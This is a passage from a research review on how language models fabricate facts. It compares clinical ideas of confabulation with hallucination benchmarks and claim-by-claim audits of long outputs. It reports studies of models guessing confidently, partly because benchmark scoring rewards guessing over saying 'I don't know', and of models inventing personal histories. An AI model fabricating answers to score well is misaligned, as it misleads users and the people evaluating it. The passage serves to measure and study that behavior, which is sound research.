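Its better-supported result is that changing one setting can turn a model that mostly refuses into one that mostly fabricates. Accuracy alone would hide this change, because it rose from 3% to 17%. It is unclear how far the result applies to other models. A model this small knows few trivia answers, and switching off the reasoning it was trained to rely on may have caused many of the refusals. The sample is also small. If the 200 responses were split evenly, the difference between 29% and 37% could easily be due to chance.

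Reasoning had a different effect in *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on unanswerable questions about videos. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for abstaining on these questions by 4 to 13 percentage points. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning barely changed its overall score, but the share of its confabulations that described something not in the video rose from 87% to 96%. *TRAPSBench* concludes that the effect depends on how developers trained the reasoning, not simply on whether a model reasons.

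### Sorting errors by whether a rewording fixes them

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues used a different test to divide errors, based on whether the model can answer correctly when asked in another way. If the model can, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from an experiment in which people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no version of the question gets the right answer or an admission of doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

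Formally, take a question with a known answer. Let c be a version of the test, meaning a particular wording, instruction and setting for how the model picks its tokens, and let r(c) be the model's response to it. Then correct(r(c)) is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it isn't, and unc(r(c)) is 1 if the response expresses uncertainty. When the original version gets a right answer, the question needs no error label. Otherwise it gets exactly one of these:

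| Label | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | correct(r(c)) = 1 for some c | At least one version gets the right answer |
| Expressed uncertainty | correct(r(c)) = 0 for every c, and unc(r(c)) = 1 for some c | No version gets the right answer, and at least one gets an admission of doubt |
| Confabulation | correct(r(c)) = 0 and unc(r(c)) = 0 for every c | Every version gets a confident wrong answer |

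The labels depend on which wordings the researchers try. If one more wording got the right answer, a confabulation would be relabeled as a semantic illusion. Trying more wordings can therefore lower the confabulation rate but not raise it, so the measured rate is an upper limit on how much the model cannot recall under any wording.

Kim and colleagues tried 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8). Changing the decoding settings also had little effect on the labels. Llama's wording was identical across conditions only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. They recommend using ten paraphrases, decoding with little or no randomness, and publishing a check that the labels have stabilized.

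A semantic illusion does not always mean that the model knows the fact well. For the typical question with this label, Gemma answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama about four. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, particularly where a question has only a few plausible answers.

The uncertainty label causes a bigger problem for anyone counting fabrications. When every instruction called for an answer, 36% of the labeled errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" changed these to 4% and 32%, although the model's replies to the original questions need not have changed. If the model answers the original question with a false birthday and then admits ignorance in another version, the question counts as expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues exclude it from hallucinations, even though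 a user who asked the original question would have received a fabrication.

They used the labels to test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answering trivia and other factual questions. Methods that detect uncertainty gave their highest suspicion scores to answers that openly expressed it, which readers can already see. When the models were allowed to answer "I don't know", these methods missed half of the remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions, though individual methods varied widely. Without that option, the methods missed about a third of each.

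The difference in correction was larger. The same methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, still a lower rate than for semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues point out that the methods saw only the original question, so the labels did not guarantee this result. But question difficulty could be a simpler explanation. A question that a model gets wrong in every version is probably harder than one it sometimes gets right, and any method would correct fewer of the hard ones.

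The researchers' audit of 91 earlier papers, which found little agreement on whether hallucinations must be confident, is also relevant to this test. Of these papers, 15% concluded that models need external knowledge, and most of those (11% of the 91) never checked whether a different wording, instruction or setting would remove the error. Yet 19 of the 24 authors surveyed ranked the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying it as the most important distinction.

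This test sorts errors independently of whether anyone asked for the information. Suppose a model dates Ida Renshaw's list of mosses to 1898 instead of 1908. The fabrication is provoked if the user asked when the list appeared, and spontaneous if the user asked only which museum she worked for and the model added the year. In both cases, the evaluator can ask for the year in ten different ways. The error is a semantic illusion if the model answers 1908 to any of them, and a confabulation if it confidently gives a wrong year every time. A false date can therefore fall into any of four combinations. The evaluator has to turn a volunteered detail into a question before applying the test, because Kim and colleagues define their labels only for questions.

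### Other borrowings from human confabulation

In an earlier paper, *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argued that confabulation reflects a drive toward storytelling, in which people and models alike fill gaps with details that make a coherent narrative. They used a program trained to recognize stories to score replies in three sets of dialogues. On average, false replies scored higher than true ones in all three sets. The averages were 0.62 against 0.52, 0.66 against 0.56, and only 0.66 against 0.64.

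Such a drive would help explain volunteered details, since a good story needs more facts than answering a question does. But the data provide little evidence of what models do on their own. People wrote the original replies in the first set and some of those in the second, and ChatGPT was instructed to produce the false replies in the last. The researchers also report that more story-like text was more coherent, but narrativity accounted for well under 1% of the variation in coherence in their statistical model.

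Concern about instructed falsehoods also led Marín (2026) to build a dataset of human fabrications. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* argues that text from a model told to write something false carries traces of that instruction, so a detector may learn to spot the traces instead of the error. Marín had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, on subjects from medicine to programming, without knowing the answers, and calls this "provoked confabulation". The false answers averaged 57 words and the matching correct ones 56, so length would not reveal which were false.

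The label describes what triggered the answers but not the clinical state, because a patient who confabulates believes the story, whereas this person knew they were guessing and had to write something anyway. The answers do show how closely a guess can resemble knowledge. One false answer, about a type of American retirement account, included an invented flat 15% withdrawal tax but used the usual financial vocabulary. Marín separates errors by whether a program that compares the meanings of texts could detect them. An answer that ignores a supplied document or is about the wrong subject is detectable in principle. Giving Sydney as the capital of Australia probably isn't, because it looks so much like the right answer. This division concerns the content of the error and applies equally to claims that nobody requested, but the dataset contains none of those.

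Two short abstracts on a University of Vienna journal site deal with deliberately eliciting confabulation. In one, *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar report that three students judged 608 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and found confabulation in 59%. The prompts were designed to cause confabulation, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The students sorted the replies into eight categories, many of them named for a kind of pressure in the prompt, such as a false assumption or a demand for precision. Individual raters agreed moderately (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The replies averaged 564 tokens, long enough for many unrequested details, but each received only one overall judgment.

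A thesis plan by Šardi and Repovš (2025), *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, comes closer to comparing degrees of elicitation. They plan to give people and models parallel memory tasks with ambiguous or misleading cues, and predict that models will confabulate more when prompts are less specific. The plan has no results yet.

### Why the split might carry over

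The descriptive half of Kopelman's distinction applies easily to language models, because sorting fabrications by trigger requires no assumption about brains or beliefs. A stronger argument for using the distinction is that requested and volunteered facts require different skills. Developers can train a model to admit when it doesn't know the answer to a direct question. In a profile or a speech, there is no question to decline, so the model has to avoid error by choosing facts it knows and leaving out the rest. Training a model to say "I don't know" more often might therefore not reduce fabrication in the details it adds to longer texts.

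Invented life stories are one kind of volunteered falsehood. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes models making claims such as "I used to volunteer on a youth crisis line". When users shared a real experience and asked the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model invented such a past in about 40% of its turns. The rate was about zero in conversations that encouraged users to rely on the model but did not invite personal stories. An instruction could also remove the behavior. These fabrications fall near the border between provoked and spontaneous, because asking a model to "respond in kind" is close to requesting a story. The results show that a test can completely miss a kind of falsehood if its prompts don't create a situation where it would naturally occur.

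*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) takes the analogy further, calling the parallel between model errors and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome "formal" and arguing that both fill gaps, proceed only forward and need someone else to check them. This argument rests on matching brief descriptions, such as damage to the hippocampus (a brain region vital for memory) with an architecture that lacks reflection. Gap-filling also explains only some patients' confabulations. The comparison treats confabulation as one thing, so even a perfect parallel would not support dividing fabrication into provoked and spontaneous kinds.

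### Why the clinical terms might mislead

Language models only respond to prompts, but a fabrication can still be called "spontaneous" if it adds information the user didn't request. However, the same calculation produces every token, whether it belongs to a date the user requested or to one the model added, so "spontaneous" may not describe anything in the model. In patients, the best evidence for a separate disorder comes from those who act on a false idea of the present. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations has no ongoing activities for such a belief to disrupt. Borrowing the clinical terms may therefore lead readers to expect two separate mechanisms, which nobody has found in models.

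Models also lack a healthy baseline. Clinicians can call a patient's score abnormal because they know how healthy people do on the same test. A small model that gets 3% of trivia questions right is not a damaged version of a model that once knew the answers, and there is no obvious normal rate to compare it with.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because healthy people confabulate too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people explained their preference for one item with plausible reasons that did not reflect how they had chosen it. Kopelman likewise thought that provoked confabulation might be a normal response to a poor memory. If the human baseline is above zero, researchers can set a comparable baseline for models by giving many of them the same tasks. They could then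 identify a model that produces unusually many spontaneous falsehoods, but this would not justify a diagnosis, which implies that something has stopped working.

### Why another division might be more useful

A classification is most valuable if it helps someone fix the error, and Kim and colleagues have the best evidence that theirs does. Their labels separate errors that existing methods corrected about 30% of the time from errors that those methods hardly ever corrected. None of these attempts produced a comparable result showing that a developer should treat provoked and spontaneous fabrications differently.

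Others divide errors by their consequences. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents that write a note diagnosing each failed attempt at a task and read it before trying again. In 16 of the 50 simulated household tasks that required at least one note, the agent repeated nearly the same note at least half the time, and none of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the right object. One agent, whose task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave, although it was given the real task again at every new attempt. The agent was prompted to write each note, so these false claims are provoked. But it also acted on them, which is Schnider's criterion for spontaneous confabulation, so the two clinical definitions give the same error opposite labels.

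The harm was less general than the example suggests. When the researchers erased the notes, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt instead of the seventh or eighth, but it still failed the other 14. Their definition also counts any note that omits the right object, even if everything in the note is true. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. With GPT-4o mini, every note mentioned the right object.

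Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, proposes another division, between ordinary and delusional confabulation, for medical uses. None of these schemes replaces a division by trigger, because they have different purposes. Knowing whether the user asked for a fact helps an evaluator decide where to look for errors. Once someone has found an error, a developer can check whether a rewording recovers the answer to learn what might help.

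### What evidence would separate these views

One experiment could test all of these attempts. A researcher would have a model state the same facts both in answer to questions and in longer texts that don't ask for them, then repeat the test after a change such as training the model to admit ignorance or giving it a reference document. If the clinical distinction carries over in the strong sense, one change should reduce false answers but not false volunteered details, and a different change should do the reverse.

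Both results are necessary. Suppose training cuts false answers from 40 to 10 per 100 questions but leaves false volunteered details at 12 per 100 claims. The volunteered errors might not have fallen because they were already rare and hard to reduce further. A second change that halved the volunteered errors without changing the rate of false answers would rule out that explanation.

If the critics are right about causes, the provoked and spontaneous error rates should rise and fall together when both are measured per claim on the same facts. If Kim and colleagues' division is the more useful one, the rewording test should predict which errors a remedy will fix, and knowing whether the user asked for the information should not improve that prediction.

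Applying both labels to the same errors would be especially informative. A researcher could turn each false detail in a set of profiles into a question and ask it in ten ways. If the model usually answered correctly, its volunteered errors would come mainly from failing to use facts it can recall. If its wrong answers to direct questions mostly stayed wrong when the questions were reworded, those errors would come from facts it cannot recall at all. Together, these results would tie the provoked–spontaneous distinction to different causes, which so far has been done only for some patients.

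## What question-driven benchmarks measure and miss

The best-known hallucination rates come from question-driven benchmarks, which are sets of fixed questions with known answers. Testers score each answer separately. Every fabrication they count is provoked, because the question asks for the fact being scored.

### Building and grading a test

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, and it soon became a standard test of what models can recall. It has 4,326 short questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers collected them. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. A writer could ask in which city the Obamas met, but not where they met, because the name of a law firm would also be right. The writer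 then looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second person answered it independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two people disagreed. After a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty, usually because a question was ambiguous or good sources disagreed.

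A language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer and marking it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the marks.

Google researchers later cleaned up the set in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They found wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected answers and gave about half of the numerical answers an acceptable range. Models that can use tools such as web search answer almost all of the resulting 1,000 questions correctly, so the scores measure unaided recall and reveal little about a chatbot that looks things up.

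*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on professional subjects such as law, health and software. GPT-5 wrote and revised the questions based on authoritative sources. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The model being tested is instructed to reply with "JUST the answer" and told that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong.

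An incorrect mark doesn't always mean a fabrication. SimpleQA's grading rules give that mark to "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James", although the reader can see that this is a guess. A model that repeats a mistake from its training text is also marked wrong. Some fabrications go uncounted, because an invented date that happens to be right is marked correct.

### From grades to scores

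Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions, where the model declines or says it doesn't know. SimpleQA has no partial category, so p is zero there. The last column of the table applies each formula to an imaginary model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 30.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
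|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c ÷ (c + p + i + a) | 50% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | c ÷ (c + i) | 71% |
| Share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers | i ÷ (p + i + a) | 40% |
| Score with a penalty of k points per wrong answer | (c − k × i) ÷ (c + p + i + a) | 30% when k = 1 |

Artificial Analysis calls the third measure the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are false, which for this model is 29% of attempts or 20% of all questions. The company's main score is the last measure with k = 1, multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

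SimpleQA's main score is an F-score, which combines the first two measures as 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + a). Models with similar F-scores can fabricate at very different rates. On SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2. Opus attempted about a third of the questions and got 16% of the whole set wrong, while Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 69% wrong, more than four times as many.

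### What current models score

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate than Opus (39% against 36%), but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right.

Scores rose quickly after that. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 on the same version of the test. In October 2026 the company replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version drops questions that had become too easy and all those already published, so its scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

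As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Since the score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 13% of the questions it attempted, but more than half of those it did not answer correctly. All three figures fairly describe the same performance, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which set of questions it is a share of.

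Most of the progress in Anthropic's models has come from answering more questions correctly rather than declining more often. Claude 4.1 Opus got about 31% of the original questions wrong and Fable 5.1 about 24%, but the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct rose from about half to nearly three-quarters. When the earlier Fable 5 took the lead in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise attributed its score to accuracy "rather than low hallucinations". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

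Other models decline to answer far more readily. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4%. A low rate does not require much knowledge, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Questions with no answer in the documents

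SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask about real facts. A test can instead ask about something that doesn't exist, as Schnider's group did when they asked patients who Princess Lolita was. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) did this with 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The experiments processed 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input.

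Roig filled a database with invented people, organizations and facts, then generated documents from it using fixed templates. Because the database is complete, Roig knows exactly what the documents contain and what they leave out. Most of the questions have answers in the documents, but some ask about an entity that appears nowhere in the collection, and others ask about a detail that a particular document omits. A model that gives a specific answer about a missing entity has certainly made it up or taken it from somewhere else, so grading doesn't require judging what the model might have known.

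With 32,000 tokens of documents and each model at its most favorable setting, the best model (GLM 4.5) fabricated answers to 1.19% of questions about facts absent from the documents. Most of the other strong models did so for 5% to 7% of these questions, and the median model for about a quarter. Finding facts and declining to invent them were separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions whose answer was in a single document, but fabricated answers to 53% of questions about absent facts.

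Fabrication usually increased with input length. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths and fell for seven. GLM 4.5 went from 1.19% to 3.19%. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens did worse there than at 32,000, and none stayed below 10%. The size of the effect varied widely. Qwen3 Next 80B went from 7% to 10%, while GLM 4.6 went from 7% to 70%. GLM 4.5 was not among the 11, so the absence of rates below 10% at the longest length partly reflects which models could take inputs that long. A longer input also contains more documents, and so more similar names and figures that could end up in a model's answer.

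These rates show how much provoked fabrication can depend on the surrounding text even when the type of question stays the same. They come from open-weight models available by early 2026, so they don't describe current frontier models.

### Does the scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep fabricating partly because developers optimize them for tests on which guessing pays. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer, but has a guess with probability q of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, the expected scores are:

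- Guess: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q
- Say "I don't know": 0

Guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever q is above zero, even if the guess is a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that score this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They argue that an extra hallucination test would do little if the tests that dominate the leaderboards still reward guesses.

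If a benchmark deducts k points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability q of being right scores q − k(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). AA-Omniscience uses k = 1, so it rewards guesses that are more likely right than wrong. Wei and colleagues consider k = 9, which requires 90% confidence, and none of the models they tested would have scored above zero. A penalty can also make refusing look too good. When AA-Omniscience launched, a model that declined every question would have placed fourth.

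The F-score still gives models an incentive to guess. Wei and colleagues warn that it rewards any guess with at least an even chance of being right, but the threshold under their formula is even lower. A guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current score, so a model with an F-score of 30% can raise its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 15% likely to be right.

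The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that an incentive exists, not how strongly it shapes models. Claude Opus 4 attempted 36% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, while GPT-4.1 attempted 99%. Both companies faced the same public leaderboards, so a developer can evidently train a model to decline questions despite the incentive.

AA-Omniscience provides another partial test, because its prompt states that a wrong answer is worse than none. Yet 35 of the 36 models tested at launch attempted at least 65% of the questions. They may have learned to guess from tests that reward it, or they may be overconfident. A model that wrongly puts its chances of being right at 80% should answer even under a penalty. Wei and colleagues found that the models they asked to state their confidence consistently overstated it. If overconfidence is the main problem, a penalty will help only once models can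 judge more accurately what they know.

### Do the same incentives explain volunteered details?

A model that answers a SimpleQA question correctly scores one point. If it adds a detail the question didn't ask for, it still scores one point whether the detail is true or false, provided the detail doesn't contradict the reference answer. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore rewards guessing at what the user asked, but doesn't directly reward volunteering anything else. On AA-Omniscience, where the prompt forbids explanation, a model optimized for the test would, if anything, learn to be brief.

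Training that rewards guessing on thousands of questions might indirectly cause volunteered falsehoods, by producing a general habit of stating specifics that carries over to profiles and speeches. This is plausible, but the argument from test scores doesn't establish it. Developers also train models on ratings of whole responses, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that if those ratings favor length and confidence over accuracy, models will move toward "detailed fabrications". That would explain volunteered falsehoods much more directly, and fixing the scoring of question benchmarks would not remove this incentive.

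Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on errors after the first stage of training, an early version of which appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The bound applies to an obscure birth date whether or not a user asked for it, so it explains how both provoked and spontaneous fabrication could arise. Their explanation of why later training fails to remove these errors fits provoked fabrication better.

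### What the format leaves out

In a benchmark, the tester picks which facts to ask about. SimpleQA's writers kept questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, the later version also favors questions that were hard for three particular newer models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar procedure for its recall test. The test's makers began with questions that reflect what many users want to know, kept the ones that were difficult for models, and required Wikipedia to support every answer.

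A model writing a profile selects its own facts, so it can stick to those it can recall accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate of roughly 44% on the deliberately hard questions in SimpleQA Verified therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the claims in its profiles would be false. Question-driven benchmarks also exclude some of the most typical spontaneous fabrications. For example, nobody could write a benchmark question about the color of Ida Renshaw's ink, because no source gives the answer.

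The format also makes abstention easy, because "I don't know" is a complete reply to a single question, and the AA-Omniscience prompt explicitly offers that option. These tests therefore can't show whether a model would leave an uncertain detail out of a profile.

Haas and colleagues found that models often add information that nobody requested, and that this confused the automatic grader. When asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 27 May 1950. The researchers therefore told the grader to consider only the part of a reply that answers the question. In one example they give the grader, a reply names the Obamas' daughters and adds their birthdays. The reply is marked "correct", and under these rules it would still be "correct" if both birthdays were wrong, because the reference answer contains only the names.

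This rule is sensible for a test of recall because it makes marks consistent and the testers have no reference for checking the additions. But it discards any spontaneous fabrications that appear. AA-Omniscience prevents most of them by asking for the answer alone. So neither benchmark can measure how many claims a model makes when it is free to choose the number.

### Two models with the same score

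Two models could each get 50 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 30, like the model in the table above. Every formula would give them the same score. If a museum then asked each for a profile of the same botanist, the first might write 15 checkable claims, of which 2% are false on average, while the second might write 45, of which 8% are false.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
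| Benchmark accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Claims in a profile | 15 | 45 |
| Share of claims that are false | 2% | 8% |
| Expected false claims per profile | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Expected true claims per profile | 14.7 | 41.4 |

The second model produces 12 times as many falsehoods because its profiles are three times as long and each claim is four times as likely to be false. If errors occur independently, about 26% of the first model's profiles contain at least one false claim, compared with about 98% of the second's.

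The expected number of falsehoods depends on both length and the error rate per claim. If the second model wrote only 15 claims at its usual error rate, the number would fall from 3.6 to 1.2. If it still wrote 45 but got only 2% wrong, the number would fall to 0.9. The second model's profiles also contain far more true information, so a user who intends to check everything might prefer them. The museum can't learn a model's typical length or its error rate per claim from the benchmark score.

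The figures are invented, and real models with equal benchmark scores may differ much less. The example shows only that the scoring does not rule out differences this large.

### The case for short questions

Question-driven benchmarks are popular partly because short answers take little time to generate and grade, so testers can run thousands of questions on every new model. Each question has a clear answer, and other researchers can repeat the test. Scores also seem fairly robust to memorized questions. Across 86 models, results on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience v1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

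Having the tester pick the facts can also be an advantage. Two models that write profiles make different claims, and one may look more accurate only because it kept to easier material. Fixed questions test both models on the same facts, including the hard ones. A provoked fabrication may also do more harm than a spontaneous one, because the user wanted that particular fact and will probably rely on it.

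Short-answer scores might also predict accuracy in longer text well enough for most purposes. A model that never learned a birth date lacks it whether a user asks for the date or the model decides to include it, and a model that knows more has more true things to choose from. Wei and colleagues nevertheless call the relationship an open research question. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, includes short questions much like SimpleQA's. Comparing scores on such questions with longer outputs from the same models is the obvious way to settle the matter. The comparison would need to cover the number of claims as well as their accuracy, because even if short answers perfectly predicted the error rate per claim, the first model in the example could still write 15 claims and the second 45.

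## Checking long outputs claim by claim

A claim audit measures how many claims a model makes when it writes freely and how many of them are wrong. An evaluator splits a long response into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves, and checks each one against evidence. The audit therefore covers details that no benchmark question would cover.

### Auditing a three-sentence biography

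Suppose a user asks a model to write about Ida Renshaw, the imaginary botanist whose surviving record covers only her moss catalogue for the Newcastle museum and its appearance in 1908. The model generates this reply:

> Ida Renshaw was a gifted botanist who catalogued the mosses of Northumberland for a museum in Newcastle. Her list appeared in 1906 and won a medal from a London society. Newcastle stands on the River Tyne.

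The auditor, usually a second language model, splits the reply into seven claims. The date and the medal become separate claims because either could be true without the other. The auditor then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Her list appeared in 1906" becomes "Ida Renshaw's list of Northumberland mosses appeared in 1906", since a search for the original wording could return someone else's list.

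Next, the auditor drops any claim that can't be checked, in this case the opinion that Renshaw was gifted. It retrieves evidence for the other six claims from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search. A judge, typically also a language model, decides whether the evidence supports each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Renshaw was a botanist | Surviving record | Supported |
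| Renshaw was gifted | Not applicable | Dropped |
| Renshaw catalogued the mosses of Northumberland | Surviving record | Supported |
| Renshaw made the catalogue for a museum in Newcastle | Surviving record | Supported |
| Renshaw's list appeared in 1906 | The record gives 1908 | Not supported |
| Renshaw's list won a medal from a London society | None found | Not supported |
| Newcastle stands on the River Tyne | Any atlas | Supported |

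Finally, the auditor combines the verdicts into a score for factual precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. Four of the six checked claims have support, so the reply's precision is 67%. The claims about the date and the medal lower the score equally, although the evidence contradicts one and neither supports nor contradicts the other. The claim about the river raises the score from 60% to 67%, although it contains no information about Renshaw.

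### FActScore, LongFact and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the method with biographies in *FActScore*. They chose 183 people who had Wikipedia pages and gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]". InstructGPT split each biography into atomic facts, and paid annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then compared each relevant fact with English Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

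A system's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. Annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated the human scores with an error below 2%. They ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models.

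Researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies in 2024 with LongFact, which has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics according to *IUQ* (2026). Its automatic checker, SAFE, looks up each claim with Google Search instead of relying on Wikipedia. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE extracts the claims, rewrites vague references and removes claims irrelevant to the prompt. VeriScore, another checker from 2024, extracts only checkable claims and uses the neighboring sentences for context, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. Its developers objected that SAFE's relevance check also removes many checkable claims.

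SAFE would probably discard the sentence about the Tyne, and VeriScore would count it as a success. Annotators in the original FActScore study had a separate label for irrelevant facts, but the published figures imply that such facts counted as failures. PerplexityAI, which often copied irrelevant search results, would have scored about 85% if those facts had been excluded.

### Precision, recall and F1 at K

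Precision takes no account of what a response leaves out. Recall would, but *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that in most cases nobody can list every claim an ideal long response should contain. LongFact's makers therefore set a target, K, for the number of supported claims a user would want. If S is the number of supported claims and T the number checked, the Renshaw biography scores as follows with a target of eight:

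| Measure | Formula | Renshaw biography, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | S ÷ T | 67% |
| Recall at K | S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1 | 50% |
| F1 at K | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 57% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays closer to the lower of the two. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets F1 to zero for a response with no supported claims, and rates a model by averaging its responses' F1 scores.

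The choice of K can determine which of two responses scores higher. For example, a short response might make 12 claims, all supported, while a long one makes 50, of which 45 are supported.

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 90% |
| F1 at 10 | 100% | 95% |
| F1 at 20 | 75% | 95% |
| F1 at 100 | 21% | 60% |

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the responses under test, so one model's score depends on which other models the evaluator includes. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift F1 at K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls this K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces K with a list of important facts drawn from retrieved documents and counts how many the response covers. This measures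 omission more directly, but the result depends on which documents the search returns.

### Results for recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company checked responses to LongFact and FActScore prompts. OpenAI's earlier model o3 went through each response and listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt, then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. Two charts titled *Average Hallucination Rate*, one with browsing disabled and one with it enabled, show the share of claims with errors. The GPT-5 figures are for its reasoning version.

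| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, people, places and other objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no browsing | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3, no browsing | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, browsing | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3, browsing | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Progress was uneven, since GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, had an error rate of only 1.1% on the second set without browsing, according to a passage from *Nature* in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*. These figures also can't be used to measure progress since ChatGPT's 58.3% in 2023, because the earlier annotators accepted only Wikipedia as evidence and counted irrelevant facts as failures.

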